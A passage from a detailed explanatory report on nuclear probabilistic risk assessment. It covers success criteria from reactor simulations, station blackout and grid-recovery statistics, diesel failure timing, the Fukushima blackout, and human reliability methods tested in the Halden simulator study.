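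The NRC reduced the requirement to one valve in six SPAR models. The plant owners' PRAs already required only one, so on this point the regulator's models had been more conservative than the industry's. The higher-power run was meant to cover similar plants with larger reactors, but it used Surry's steam generators, and the analysts noted that they had not examined the effect of other types.

For boiling-water reactors, the NRC gave new credit to the control rod drive pumps, which move the control rods but also send a modest flow of water into the reactor. In one set of simulations of Peach Bottom, a relief valve stuck open and the main high-pressure injection systems failed. With one control rod drive pump running from the start and another from 20 minutes, the cladding temperature peaked at about 1,030 degrees. With no high-pressure injection, it reached 1,722 degrees, still below the limit,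 because the open valve lowered the pressure enough for the low-pressure pumps to work. In the revised models, two control rod drive pumps are enough once a main high-pressure system has worked for a time, and one is enough late in an accident.

### The effect on core damage frequency

In the chapters that apply these results to the SPAR models, Esmaili and colleagues give each sequence's share of the total core damage frequency under the old criteria, which sets an upper limit on the effect of the changes. They do not give a core damage frequency before and after the changes.

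At Surry, the sequence in which all feedwater is lost and feed and bleed fails contributed 9.3 percent of the CDF from internal events, which exclude hazards such as earthquakes. A similar sequence that starts with the loss of an electrical bus contributed about 11 percent, and one that starts with a loss of grid power contributed a similar share. Together, the three contributed about 30 percent. If the new criterion had eliminated feed and bleed failures in all three, the CDF would have fallen by about that much, plus a little from smaller sequences. The real reduction must be smaller, because feed and bleed can also fail when the pumps don't start.

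The accumulator change can have almost no effect on Surry's total CDF, because all large breaks together contributed 0.06 percent of it. Even a factor as large as the 298 in the three-pump example barely changes a plant's CDF if the system matters only in rare accidents.

The valve criterion matters much more when assessing the risk from a broken valve. Each Surry reactor has two relief valves. If feed and bleed needs both, one broken valve disables it, and the risk from every sequence that depends on it rises sharply until the valve is back in service. If it needs only one, the reactor loses just its spare. The NRC uses SPAR models to judge how serious such faults are, so a cautious criterion that requires both valves could make an ordinary valve fault look like a major loss of safety.

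### What later simulations added

The NRC's *Compendium of Analyses to Investigate Select Level 1 Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2014) tested assumptions behind this kind of work. It again compared possible stand-ins for core damage and recommended 2,200 degrees for MELCOR studies of reactors at full power. It also found that some modeling assumptions, such as the size of the leak when a steam generator tube ruptures, have an important influence on how an accident unfolds.

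The same report analyzed a loss of all feedwater using the best-estimate-plus-uncertainty method. The analysts assigned probability distributions to inputs such as the reactor's power, the pump flow, the size of the relief valve opening and the time when injection starts. They ran the simulation with sets of 50 and 100 random samples to get a distribution of peak cladding temperatures. They then compared this with a distribution for the temperature at which damage begins. The overlap between the two gives a probability that the equipment is not enough. Analysts could use this kind of probability to weight a doubtful criterion, instead of the invented 5 percent in the three-pump example.

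Corson, Helton and colleagues (2016) extended the Surry and Peach Bottom work to Byron Unit 1, another pressurized-water reactor, with further realistic calculations of equipment needs and operator timing. In 2018 Dennis and Campbell announced a similar study of an older type of boiling-water reactor. The NRC published that study, which covers the Duane Arnold plant, in October 2020, again under the title *Confirmatory Thermal-Hydraulic Analysis to Support Specific Success Criteria*.

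The Duane Arnold simulations confirmed many of the existing assumptions. They also supported several changes that the NRC presented as candidates for the SPAR models. One control rod drive pump, at the increased flow available after a shutdown, was enough to replace the water that the reactor loses. Two pumps supplied enough water for the operators to bring the reactor to cold shutdown. Crediting these pumps in the models would lower the calculated risk.

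Another finding would raise it. The models did not check whether the condensate storage tank, a large outdoor supply of clean water, was available. Long-term high-pressure injection depends on this tank, and the NRC called the availability of injection without it "questionable at best." The study also recommended adding portable emergency equipment to the models.

Another group of runs covered accidents in which the containment building fails before the core does. The sudden drop in pressure can make the water in the suppression pool boil, and pumps designed for liquid water may then stop working. *SPAR Model Structural Efficiencies* (Schroeder, Henry and Ma, 2013) had listed emergency cooling after containment failure among the technical issues judged to influence the baseline CDF most. SPAR models historically gave no credit for injection after containment failure, although some newer versions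 gave a little. The Duane Arnold runs suggested that, depending on the size of the hole, pressure might fall far enough for operators to restart high-pressure injection, and the NRC proposed that the models could include this action.

### What happens after 24 hours

The analyst also has to choose when to end the simulation. The conventional 24-hour mission time works well if the plant is stable by then, but if it isn't, the result can depend on the end time chosen. Dennis and Campbell note that the 24-hour convention does not apply when core damage is imminent.

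Two of the runs by Esmaili and colleagues began with a half-inch break in a pipe at Surry and included no high-pressure recirculation. In the run without containment sprays, the water level fell below the top of the fuel after 17.8 hours, and the cladding reached the limit of 2,200 degrees after 25.1 hours. In the run with sprays, which drew on the same tank as the injection pumps, the cladding reached that limit after 21.4 hours. A strict 24-hour rule would count the run without sprays as a success and the run with them as a failure, even though the core was heading toward damage in both.

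A core that is cool at 24 hours may also need more water to stay cool. In a simulated rupture of five steam generator tubes, with a relief valve stuck open, the tank of emergency water for the steam generators ran dry after 22.2 hours. The fuel was still below 550 degrees at 24 hours, but the operators would eventually have had to refill the tank.

The PRA standard requires more evaluation of sequences that are not stable at 24 hours. The analyst can classify the sequence as a form of plant damage, extend the mission time until the plant reaches an acceptable condition, or add repairs and operator actions to the model. According to Dennis and Campbell, the standard's 72-hour definition of a success path applies only in one method of assessing earthquakes.

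Extending a sequence to 48 or 72 hours adds tasks to the success criterion. Operators may have to refill the condensate storage tank, restore cooling to the suppression pool, connect another source of water, or vent the containment building again. Equipment also has longer to fail, and for a pump with a small, constant failure rate per hour, tripling the mission time roughly triples the chance that it stops. Physical conditions become harder to predict too, because rooms without ventilation heat up until equipment deteriorates or people can't enter, and small errors in leak rates or starting water levels accumulate. Some of these effects add to the calculated risk, while credit for repairs reduces it, so a longer mission time isn't automatically more conservative.

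### What simulation cannot settle

Analysts can arrive at different success criteria for nearly identical plants. Dennis and Campbell attribute this to variation between computer codes, the "user effect" of different people setting up the same problem, and assumptions such as which water level prompts the operators to act. The NRC's 2014 report provides the best evidence that the choice of code need not matter. It found good agreement between MELCOR and version 4 of the Modular Accident Analysis Program, the code most widely used by the U.S. industry. That comparison covered only accidents in which all feedwater is lost, so it doesn't establish agreement for fast pipe breaks or failed containment buildings.

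The outcome of the simulated half-inch break at Surry depended on whether the analysts assumed that a relief valve would stick open. The valve opened and closed repeatedly, and plant data gave a 0.28 percent chance that it would stick open each time. In some runs, Esmaili and colleagues assumed that it would stick after 247 openings, when the cumulative probability reaches one half. It stuck after 50 minutes, the pressure fell, and the low-head pumps were later able to recirculate water and keep the core cool. In the runs that ended in core damage after 21 and 25 hours, the analysts had assumed that the valve never stuck. Assuming that the valve worked perfectly therefore produced the worse result, although such an assumption would normally be optimistic. Other data sources would have put the sticking point anywhere from 56 to 880 openings.

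The problem is harder for passive safety systems, which rely on gravity, natural circulation and heat conduction, and need little or no outside power or help from operators. Many new reactor designs depend on them. Thornsbury, Howard and colleagues review ways of estimating their reliability in *EPRI Guidance for Passive System Reliability Analysis* (2026), written for the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body. They point out that a passive system can fail even when no part is broken. If the water is slightly too warm or the resistance in a pipe slightly too high, circulation may be too weak to remove the heat. A k-out-of-n criterion can't describe this kind of failure, because every component works.

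One method in the review, Reliability Methods for Passive Systems, defines failure as crossing a performance threshold and uses realistic simulations to find which conditions cause it. Early applications often relied on cautious or bounding assumptions because the method gave little guidance on probabilities. Another method, Assessment of Passive System Reliability, uses many simulations to map the boundary between success and failure across all the important conditions. Analysts then sample from the likely range of each condition and count how often the system fails. The result depends heavily on the ranges they choose.

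Suppose a passive system must deliver 100 units of flow and a simulation predicts 130. If the error in the prediction follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 units, the system fails about once in 44 demands. If the analyst assumes a standard deviation of 7.5 units and changes nothing else, the estimated failure rate falls to about once in 32,000 demands. These numbers are invented, but Thornsbury and colleagues report that including uncertainty in models, inputs and starting conditions has changed published reliability estimates by orders of magnitude in some cases.

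More computing power helps with only part of this. Thornsbury and colleagues recommend fitting a simpler formula to a limited set of detailed simulations, so that analysts can test many more combinations of conditions. Any error in the original code carries over to the formula, and new designs have little operating experience to check it against. Regulators have generally accepted these analyses as supporting evidence. They look for adequate safety margins rather than a precise failure probability, and licensing analysts often keep bounding assumptions where nobody can quantify the uncertainty well.

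## Outage records and the time allowed for recovery

Engineers can simulate how long a reactor core survives without electric power, but they need records of past outages to estimate how likely the power is to return in time. Loss of grid power is the best-documented recovery problem in nuclear PRA because American plants report these events to the NRC and analysts have worked out how long each one lasted.

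A nuclear plant relies on the grid to run its safety equipment. If the grid connection fails, emergency diesel generators start and feed the safety buses, the switchboards that supply this equipment. A station blackout begins when the plant loses both the grid and its emergency diesels. The batteries still work, so the operators keep their instruments and can control some valves. Pumps driven by steam or by their own engines can go on cooling the core.

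A plant's coping time is how long it can keep the core cool during a station blackout. The limit is often the batteries, which typically last several hours without recharging. When they run down, the operators lose their instruments and control of the steam-driven pumps. Heavy leaks from the coolant pump seals can cut the coping time to about two hours, as in the simulated Surry blackout. The deadline for restoring power must also leave enough time for the pumps to restart and cool the core. In *Nuclear "Station Blackout"*, the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists divides the problem into improving the odds that power returns before the batteries run down and reducing the chance of a meltdown if it doesn't.

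In 1988 the NRC issued a rule that requires every plant to withstand a station blackout for a specified time. The industry had objected that a plant was extremely unlikely to lose the grid and its diesels together, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Dark and Dangerous*. The Vogtle plant in Georgia lost both on March 20, 1990. The reactor was shut down at the time, one of its two diesels was out for maintenance, and the other started and then stopped. The crew restarted it after 36 minutes.

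### What the outage records show

The NRC's *Reevaluation of Station Blackout Risk at Nuclear Power Plants* (2005) analyzed outages from 1986 to 2004. The agency began the work after the blackout of August 14, 2003, which cut off nine American reactors. Idaho National Laboratory (INL) maintains these records for the NRC, and its *Analysis of Loss-of-Offsite-Power Events 2023 Update* (Johnson and Ma, 2024) extended the data through 2023.

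Both studies sort outages into four categories. Plant-centered outages begin in the plant's own equipment, and switchyard outages begin in the yard where the transmission lines arrive. Grid outages begin in the network beyond the yard, and weather outages come from storms with widespread effects. A lightning strike usually counts as a plant or switchyard outage because it does its damage in one place. The table lists outage frequencies per 1,000 reactor-years of operation for reactors that were running when they lost power.

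| Category | Events, 1997–2004 | Frequency | Events, 2009–2023 | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | 1 | 2.1 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Switchyard | 7 | 10.4 | 9 | 7.0 |
| Grid | 13 | 18.6 | 7 | 5.5 |
| Weather | 3 | 4.8 | 10 | 7.4 |
| All | 24 | 35.9 | 32 | 23.6 |

Outages have become rarer. The NRC put their frequency at 120 per 1,000 reactor-years for 1968 to 1985 and 36 for 1997 to 2004, and no American reactor lost grid power in 2022 or 2023. A single day can distort these averages. Without the 2003 blackout, the 1997 to 2004 figure would have been 25, and the NRC could not predict how often such an event would recur.

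For blackout risk, the duration of an outage matters as much as its frequency. To turn past outages into a curve, the analysts take the logarithm of each recovery time and calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the logarithms. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, the recovery times follow a lognormal distribution, and the probability that power is still off after t hours is

G(t) = 1 − Φ((ln t − μ)/σ),

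where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. For weather outages, Johnson and Ma found μ = 1.83 and σ = 1.99. Half of these outages therefore last longer than e^1.83, or 6.2 hours, and 59 percent last longer than four hours. The mean is 44 hours because a few outages last for many days.

| Category | Still off after 4 hours, 2005 study | Still off after 4 hours, 2024 study | Still off after 24 hours, 2005 study | Still off after 24 hours, 2024 study |
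|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | 4.8% | 35% | 0.1% | 11% |
| Switchyard | 7.9% | 27% | 0.2% | 4.6% |
| Grid | 15% | 22% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| Weather | 38% | 59% | 11% | 25% |

The newer curves are worse in every category. Multiplying each category's frequency by the probability that its outages last more than four hours, then adding the results, gives 5.6 such outages per 1,000 reactor-years in the older study and 9.1 in the newer one. For outages longer than a day, the figure rises from 0.6 to 2.8. Long outages appear to have become more common even though the total number of outages fell, and an owner who looked only at the total would conclude that the risk had dropped.

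That increase may be smaller for running reactors than it looks, because both studies combine their recovery times with those of reactors that were already shut down. Johnson and Ma found that recovery times grew significantly between 1997 and 2023 at shut-down reactors, but found no significant trend at running ones. Their trend lines for 2023 are at about 31 hours for shut-down reactors and 2.6 hours for running ones. A combined curve could therefore overstate how long recovery takes after an outage at full power.

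The choice of years also affects the curves. Johnson and Ma would have preferred to use the latest 15 years, but those recovery times did not fit a lognormal distribution, so they used data going back to 1997. They warned that including too many older, shorter outages would make the curves optimistic. The samples are also small, with only 20 weather outages, for which varying μ by one standard error either way gives medians from 4 to 10 hours.

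The recovery times involve judgment. The curves use the time at which staff could have restored grid power to a safety bus, which may be earlier than when they did. A crew with working diesel generators has little reason to hurry, so the actual times would make recovery look slower than it needs to be. The estimated times remove this bias only if the analysts correctly judge how quickly the crew could have restored power in an emergency.

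In 2005 the NRC put the average frequency of core damage from station blackouts at about 3 in a million per reactor-year, down from about 20 in a million in the 1980s. It attributed the drop to changes to the plants, better equipment and better models. Weather caused 13 percent of the power outages at running reactors but accounted for 28 percent of the core damage frequency from blackouts, because weather outages last longer.

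### When the diesel fails

The analyst now has to combine the recovery curve with the chance that the diesels fail. In an example with invented figures, a plant has one diesel that fails at a rate of 0.001 per hour while it runs, and the mission time is 24 hours. The probability that the diesel fails during the mission is 1 − e^(−0.024), or 0.0237. The plant has a coping time of four hours, and recovery times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of four hours, so the probability that the grid is still off after t hours is e^(−t/4).

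The simplest model assumes that every diesel failure happens at time zero, when the grid goes down. The core is then damaged if the diesel fails and the grid is still off four hours later:

0.0237 × e^(−1) = 0.0087.

This is too pessimistic, because most of the failures happen later. If a diesel runs for twelve hours before it breaks, the grid has had twelve hours to return and the batteries have stayed charged, so the four hours of coping time begin when the diesel stops.

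| Diesel fails after | Damage requires an outage longer than | Probability of such an outage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | 4 hours | 0.37 |
| 4 hours | 8 hours | 0.14 |
| 8 hours | 12 hours | 0.050 |
| 12 hours | 16 hours | 0.018 |
| 20 hours | 24 hours | 0.0025 |

To include every possible failure time, the analyst multiplies the chance that the diesel fails at each moment by the chance that the outage outlasts that moment by four hours, and adds up the products. In general, if f(t) is the probability density of a diesel failure at time t, M is the mission time and c is the coping time, the probability of damage is

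∫₀ᴹ f(t) × G(t + c) dt.

In the example this becomes

∫₀²⁴ 0.001 e^(−0.001t) × e^(−(t+4)/4) dt = 0.0015.

Assuming that all the failures happen at time zero therefore overstates the probability of damage by a factor of six. An analyst who gave no credit for recovery would use 0.0237, which is 16 times too high.

The factor of six is roughly the mission time divided by the mean recovery time, 24/4. A longer mission increases the discrepancy. With a mission time of 72 hours, the time-zero model gives 0.026, three times its previous result, while the integral stays at 0.0015 because hardly any outages in this example last beyond the first day. A longer coping time reduces both results by the same factor, which would be 2.7 if bigger batteries extended it from four hours to eight.

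With two independent diesels, either of which is enough, a blackout begins only when the second fails. That tends to happen late in the mission, so the time-zero assumption overstates the risk by a factor of about 18. Shared causes weaken this effect, as they did for the three pumps. If 5 percent of each diesel's failures come from a cause that stops both at once, the factor falls to about 7.5.

### The same calculation with recorded outages

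The exponential curve is convenient but fits the outage records badly. It puts the chance of an outage lasting a full day at 0.25 percent, while Johnson and Ma's curve for weather-related outages puts it at 25 percent. The table repeats the calculation with their four curves and the same single diesel generator.

| Type of outage | All failures at time zero | Failures spread over 24 hours | Ratio |
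|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.0053 | 0.0014 | 3.9 |
| Switchyard | 0.0063 | 0.0022 | 2.8 |
| Plant | 0.0082 | 0.0041 | 2.0 |
| Weather | 0.0139 | 0.0081 | 1.7 |

Timing matters less here than in the exponential example because long outages are more common. Under an exponential distribution, an outage that has already lasted twelve hours is as likely to end in the next four as one that has just begun. In the outage records, a new weather outage has a 59 percent chance of lasting at least four hours, but one that has already lasted twelve hours has an 86 percent chance of lasting at least four more. The easy repairs are finished by then, and most of the remaining outages involve serious damage. A diesel that fails late therefore leaves the plant in a worse position than it would be under the exponential model.

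Some diesel generators also fail immediately, and the time-zero assumption is correct for these. *System Study* (Ma, 2025) used the NRC's plant models to estimate the probability that the emergency power system would fail at each of 93 American reactors. The average was 0.00057 when the generators only had to start and 0.0018 when they also had to run for 24 hours. If the first figure represents failures at time zero and the rest are spread evenly over the day, the time-zero assumption overstates the risk by a factor of 2.0 for grid outages and 1.4 for weather outages. These factors are rough because the start-only case also left out failures of the cooling systems that the generators need.

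Ma's results also show that an extra generator can add little reliability. The average 24-hour failure probability was 0.0030 for plants that need one of two generators and 0.0013 for plants that need one of three. A third generator would reduce the probability far more if generators failed independently, although the two groups of plants also differ in other ways.

### Where credit for recovery becomes optimistic

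Spreading diesel failures over the mission corrects a conservatism, but the integral assumes that the cause of the outage affects neither the diesels nor the speed of repair. There are several reasons in the outage records to doubt this assumption.

The most obvious mistake is to use an average recovery curve for a severe storm. If Johnson and Ma's four curves are weighted by the frequency of each type of outage, the average curve has 11 percent of outages lasting more than a day. The curve for weather outages alone has 25 percent. The average is suitable for estimating the plant's total risk over a year, as long as diesels fail equally often in every kind of outage. It is too optimistic for assessing a hurricane that arrives while one diesel is out for maintenance. Even the weather category combines thunderstorms and snow with hurricanes and tornadoes, which are more likely to wreck transmission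 lines.

A storm, flood or earthquake can also damage the diesels. Suppose one outage in a hundred comes from an event that destroys the diesel immediately and keeps the grid off for days. In the exponential example, the probability of core damage rises from 0.0015 to 0.0114, nearly eight times as high. Even if only one outage in a thousand were of this kind, the probability would rise by about two-thirds. For these events, assuming that the diesel fails at time zero isn't conservative.

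The shutdown of a large reactor can also cause the plant to lose grid power, because the grid suddenly loses the reactor's output while the plant's emergency equipment starts drawing power. Johnson and Ma cite a study that put the probability of losing grid power after a large pipe break at 2 percent, about 300 times the chance of an outage at a running reactor on an ordinary day. An analyst who multiplied the frequency of pipe breaks by the everyday chance of an outage would badly underestimate how often the two occur together.

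Reactors at the same site can lose grid power together. Between 2009 and 2023, sites with more than one reactor had 22 outages, six of which cut grid power to every reactor on the site. Those six included both of the outages caused by grid problems and two of the three caused by weather. Some plants can draw electricity from a neighboring reactor, but a model should not give full credit for this when the neighbor may need its own diesel generators. If two reactors lose power together, they may also need the same electricians at the same time.

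Crediting repairs to the diesels raises similar problems. If a crew has a 50 percent chance of repairing the diesel within the coping time, an analyst can halve the probability of damage only if the repair is independent of the effort to restore the grid, with enough people and parts for both. Whether the credit is valid also depends on why the diesel failed. A crew may be able to restart a generator that tripped on a false alarm, as at Vogtle, but contaminated fuel can disable every generator on the site until someone replaces the fuel. Repair records from ordinary days are a poor guide because those crews had working lights and suppliers who could reach the plant.

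After power returns to the switchyard, staff still have to connect it to the pumps. Johnson and Ma list separate restoration times for the switchyard and the safety buses, and they base their recovery curves on the bus times. However, in most recorded outages the diesels were running and the batteries were charged. Many of the large circuit breakers between the switchyard and the pumps need battery power to close. After the batteries run down, staff may have to close breakers by hand or bring in portable batteries, without the instruments that would show whether the equipment is safe to energize. A recovery curve based on plants with charged batteries is therefore too optimistic for the hours after the coping time ends.

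### The loss of power at Fukushima Daiichi

All of these problems occurred together at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. The earthquake of March 11, 2011, cut the plant's connections to the grid, and the emergency diesels started as designed. Less than an hour later, the tsunami flooded most of the diesels and much of the switchgear that distributed their power. Units 1 to 4 lost all alternating current. Units 1, 2 and 4 also lost battery power almost immediately, so their crews lost the coping time that batteries normally provide. Unit 3's batteries lasted longer before running down. One air-cooled diesel at Unit 6 survived, and workers used it to supply Units 5 and 6.

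The plant's owner sent generator trucks, but damaged roads and heavy traffic delayed them. Much of the switchgear was under water or wrecked, so workers had to find a usable connection and drag heavy cables to it through debris. They had just connected a truck to equipment at Unit 2 on the afternoon of March 12 when a hydrogen explosion at Unit 1 damaged the cable. In the control rooms, staff wired up car batteries to read a few instruments. Grid power did not reach the equipment at Unit 2 until March 20, nine days after the earthquake, and by then the cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 had melted.

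Johnson and Ma's weather curve, extended to nine days, gives about a 4 percent chance that an outage lasts that long, so the length of the outage was not extraordinary in itself. But one event cut off the grid, flooded the diesels and batteries, and obstructed the people trying to repair them. A model that treated these failures as independent would have multiplied their separate probabilities, making the accident look far less likely than it was.

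The Union of Concerned Scientists viewed the models more favorably, taking the Fukushima accident as a strong sign that the calculations were more right than wrong, because blackouts accounted for 58 percent of the calculated core damage risk at Oyster Creek and Millstone Unit 1, two American reactors similar in design to Fukushima's Unit 1. The accident supports the models' ranking of blackout as a leading danger for this type of reactor. It is much weaker evidence for the calculated frequency, because a model can identify the right kind of accident while leaving out the flood that causes it.

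A risk model can give shared damage a separate branch, with its own recovery curve or no credit for recovery, and keep the ordinary curves for ordinary outages. In *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Project*, Hunter, Schroeder and colleagues (2022) built a detailed model of an American plant with two reactors as it stood in 2012. They use separate fault trees for emergency power and for the recovery of grid power, so an analyst can change one without changing the other.

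The American industry has since added portable pumps and generators under a program called FLEX, with protected storage on site and more equipment available from elsewhere. Many plants have fitted better pump seals, which leak less during a blackout. Hunter and colleagues note that both measures reduce the risk. They work mainly by extending the coping time, so the plant depends less on how quickly the grid returns. But portable equipment still has to be connected before the core overheats, and a storm that blocks the road to the plant can delay both the equipment and the repair crew.

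## Simulator experiments and accidents: how far to count on operators

When a success criterion depends on someone acting in time, the analyst has to estimate how likely that person is to fail. Engineers call this work human reliability analysis (HRA). It rests on much less data than the outage curves, because plants rarely need most of these actions.

### From a deadline to an error probability

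The analyst first gets the deadline from a reactor simulation. Suppose the core will overheat unless the crew starts feed and bleed within 60 minutes of losing feedwater. The cue, a low water level in the steam generators, appears after 10 minutes, and starting the pumps and opening the valves takes 5 minutes. That leaves 45 minutes for the crew to work out what is wrong and decide what to do.

A time-reliability curve turns this margin into a probability. Analysts fit the curve to the times that crews have taken in simulators. If those times follow a lognormal distribution, like the outage recovery times, the chance that a crew is still undecided when its time runs out is

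P = 1 − Φ(ln(T/m)/σ),

where T is the time left for diagnosis and decision, m is the median time that crews need, and σ and Φ mean the same as in the outage formula. The table uses invented values of 15 minutes for m and 0.6 for σ.

| Deadline from the simulation | Time left to diagnose and decide | Chance of deciding too late |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.50 |
| 45 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.12 |
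| 60 minutes | 45 minutes | 0.034 |
| 90 minutes | 75 minutes | 0.0037 |

If an analyst cautiously moves the deadline from 60 minutes to 45, the estimated chance that the crew fails almost quadruples. The analyst then adds the chance that the crew decides correctly but carries out the action incorrectly.

A plant's own figures show a similar effect. *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) lists error probabilities for stopping the reactor coolant pumps to protect their seals. If success means preventing heavy leakage, the crew has 30 minutes to stop the pumps and fails 5.7 times in 10,000. If success means keeping leakage to a minimum, the crew has 16 minutes and fails 18 times in 10,000. The chance of a mistake in carrying out the action stays at about 4 in 10,000, while the chance of failing to diagnose and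 decide in time rises tenfold.

The deadline may also vary from one accident to the next, as it does for nitrogen injection at British gas-cooled reactors. One criterion that El-Shanawany listed requires injection to begin within five hours, although the crew would often have much longer. We can use his time bands to calculate the effect of applying the five-hour limit to every accident. The shares and error probabilities below are invented.

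| Time available | Share of shutdowns | Error probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 6 hours | 10% | 0.010 | 0.0010 |
| 6 to 12 hours | 40% | 0.003 | 0.0012 |
| More than 12 hours | 50% | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

The contributions add up to 0.0027. Applying the shortest deadline to every shutdown gives 0.010, nearly four times as high. Like the average outage curve, the lower figure is suitable for a yearly estimate, but not for a day when the owner knows that the reactor's recent operation has left the crew only five hours.

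Time-reliability curves give implausibly low failure probabilities when the deadline is long. With a full day, the formula above gives about one in 60 trillion. EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010) explains that analysts developed another method, based on causes of error, because extra time does not correct every mistake. A crew with a misleading instrument may stay wrong all day. The plant in the seal example uses the higher of the two methods' probabilities.

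This arithmetic applies only if the action is feasible. Under guidance on manual actions, which is most detailed for fires, the analyst checks whether a clear cue will reach the crew, whether a procedure covers the action, and whether the staff have practiced it. Enough people must be free, and they must be able to reach the equipment and have the tools, keys and power to operate it. Staff then walk through the action while someone times them. The measured time must leave a margin before the deadline, because a drill can't reproduce smoke, confusion or every slow crew. If the action fails any of these tests, the analyst assumes the operators always fail.

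### When one mistake follows another

A crew that misunderstands an accident may get several actions wrong for the same reason. Multiplying the error probabilities as if the errors were independent would then understate the risk, much as it does for pumps with a shared cause of failure.

Most analysts handle this with equations from a 1983 handbook, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). If k is the chance of failing the second action on its own, the chance of failing it after failing the first is

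a + (1 − a) × k,

where a is the degree of dependence. THERP offers five values for a: 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1. The table applies them to two actions that each fail one time in a hundred.

| Dependence | Second action fails after the first has failed | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.010 | 0.00010 |
| Low | 0.060 | 0.00060 |
| Moderate | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | 0.51 | 0.0051 |
| Complete | 1.00 | 0.010 |

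The analyst's choice of dependence level can change the result by a factor of 100. Even at low dependence, the chance of a second failure is above 5 percent, however easy the second action is.

*Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that these five values have no documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than 40 years. Yang and Park tried to estimate *a* from the errors of student operators who raised a simulated reactor's power from 2 to 50 percent. They used students because professionals rarely made mistakes on the simplified simulator.

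For eight example pairs of actions, Yang and Park's estimates of a ranged from 20 to 100 percent, far above THERP's value for low dependence. The evidence for these estimates is very weak. One of the 100 percent estimates rests on a single student, in 16 trials, who failed the earlier action and then the later one. All eight examples also include at least one trial with both failures, so they can't show how often dependence is absent. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary.

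Analysts also set a floor on the joint probability of several human errors, because no model includes every reason why a crew might fail. EPRI quotes NRC guidance that suggests a floor of about 1 in 100,000, since it is hard to rule out "random events such as even a heart attack." If three independent actions each have a 1 in 100 chance of failure, the calculated chance that all three fail is 1 in a million, and the floor raises it tenfold. Thornsbury and colleagues, citing the 2024 edition of the PRA standard, report that it requires analysts to define a floor.

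EPRI found no objective evidence behind the lower limits in use for human error probabilities. The French MERMOS method adds a residual error probability of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 to each action, and the lowest value that the NRC's SPAR-H method can produce for one action is about 1 in 80,000. Such limits can be too pessimistic. EPRI describes a boiling-water reactor whose crew has tens of hours to start cooling the suppression pool, with several ways of doing it and plenty of help. A typical analysis gives a 1 in 100,000 chance that they never do. Because the equipment is so reliable, even this small probability can contribute significantly to the core damage frequency, which EPRI considers unrealistic.

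Thornsbury and colleagues describe a method, completed by EPRI in 2025, that treats shared human error more like common-cause failure. The analyst groups actions that serve the same purpose and asks what single misunderstanding could make them all fail. In their example, seven actions protect the pump seals. Multiplying the seven error probabilities as if they were independent would give about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶, while the new method gives two estimates for the whole group, 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ and 5 × 10⁻⁴.

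The higher estimate represents a crew that concentrates on the wrong problem. The method recommends a probability of 5 in 10,000 when the crew has less than an hour, and 5 in 100,000 when it has longer and other staff can arrive to help. The floor is separate from these figures, and the analyst adds it to the fault tree as another event. Thornsbury and colleagues cite a fire at the Robinson plant during which the crew overlooked seal cooling. In April 2026, peer reviewers found no fundamental flaw in the method but asked for more documentation of how analysts should identify the groups.

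### What analysts predicted and what crews did

The best test of these methods took place at a research simulator in Halden, Norway. The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) describes how 14 licensed crews responded to accidents in a simulated pressurized-water reactor. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted the results without seeing them. The crews didn't know the scenarios in advance, and the staff who analyzed their performance didn't know the predictions.

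Each accident had a simple and a complicated version. In one accident, a steam generator tube ruptured and leaked reactor water into the steam system. The complicated version added a broken steam line and disabled the radiation instruments that would normally reveal the leak. In the other accident, the plant lost all feedwater and the crew had to start feed and bleed.

In the complicated version of the feedwater accident, a crew that followed the procedure literally would never start feed and bleed. The procedure required crews to start it when the water level fell below 12 percent in two of the three steam generators, but two of the three level indicators had stuck slightly above 12 percent. A weak pump also encouraged crews to keep trying to restore feedwater.

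*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016), which combines this study with a later American one, gives the number of crews that failed each action. The table shows some of the Halden results.

| Action | Conditions | Crews that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate the ruptured steam generator | Simple | 1 of 14 |
| Isolate the ruptured steam generator | Complicated | 7 of 14 |
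| Close the backup to a leaking relief valve within five minutes | Indicator shows "open" | 0 of 7 |
| Close the backup to a leaking relief valve within five minutes | Indicator shows "closed" | 7 of 7 |
| Start feed and bleed before the steam generators run dry | Simple | 0 of 10 |
| Start feed and bleed before the steam generators run dry | Complicated | 7 of 10 |
| Start feed and bleed within 25 minutes after they run dry | Complicated, crews that missed the earlier deadline | 0 of 7 |

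The NRC's summary reports no failures in the simple version of the first action, but the later paper reports one. Because of simulator problems, the feedwater results cover only ten crews.

The feedwater results depend more on the success criterion than on the crews. In the complicated version, 70 percent of the crews failed to start feed and bleed before the steam generators ran dry, but all of them started it before the core was in danger. The studies deliberately used stricter criteria than many PRAs do, because the experimenters needed to observe clear failures. An analyst who used the 70 percent figure in a model whose criterion is core damage would greatly overestimate the chance that operators fail.

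The relief valve results depend almost entirely on the indicator. Every crew had five minutes to do the same simple task, so a time-reliability curve based only on the deadline would give both groups the same error probability.

The analysts recognized that the complicated cases were harder, and nearly all of their error probabilities for the first feed-and-bleed deadline were above 10 percent. Many of these were still below the range that the simulator results supported, as were a notable number of the predictions for the misleading valve indicator and the hidden tube rupture. Some teams of analysts correctly described the problems that crews would face but did not raise the error probability to match. Many also treated diagnosis as finished once the crew picked a procedure, whereas crews in the simulator kept interpreting readings and making decisions as they worked through the steps.

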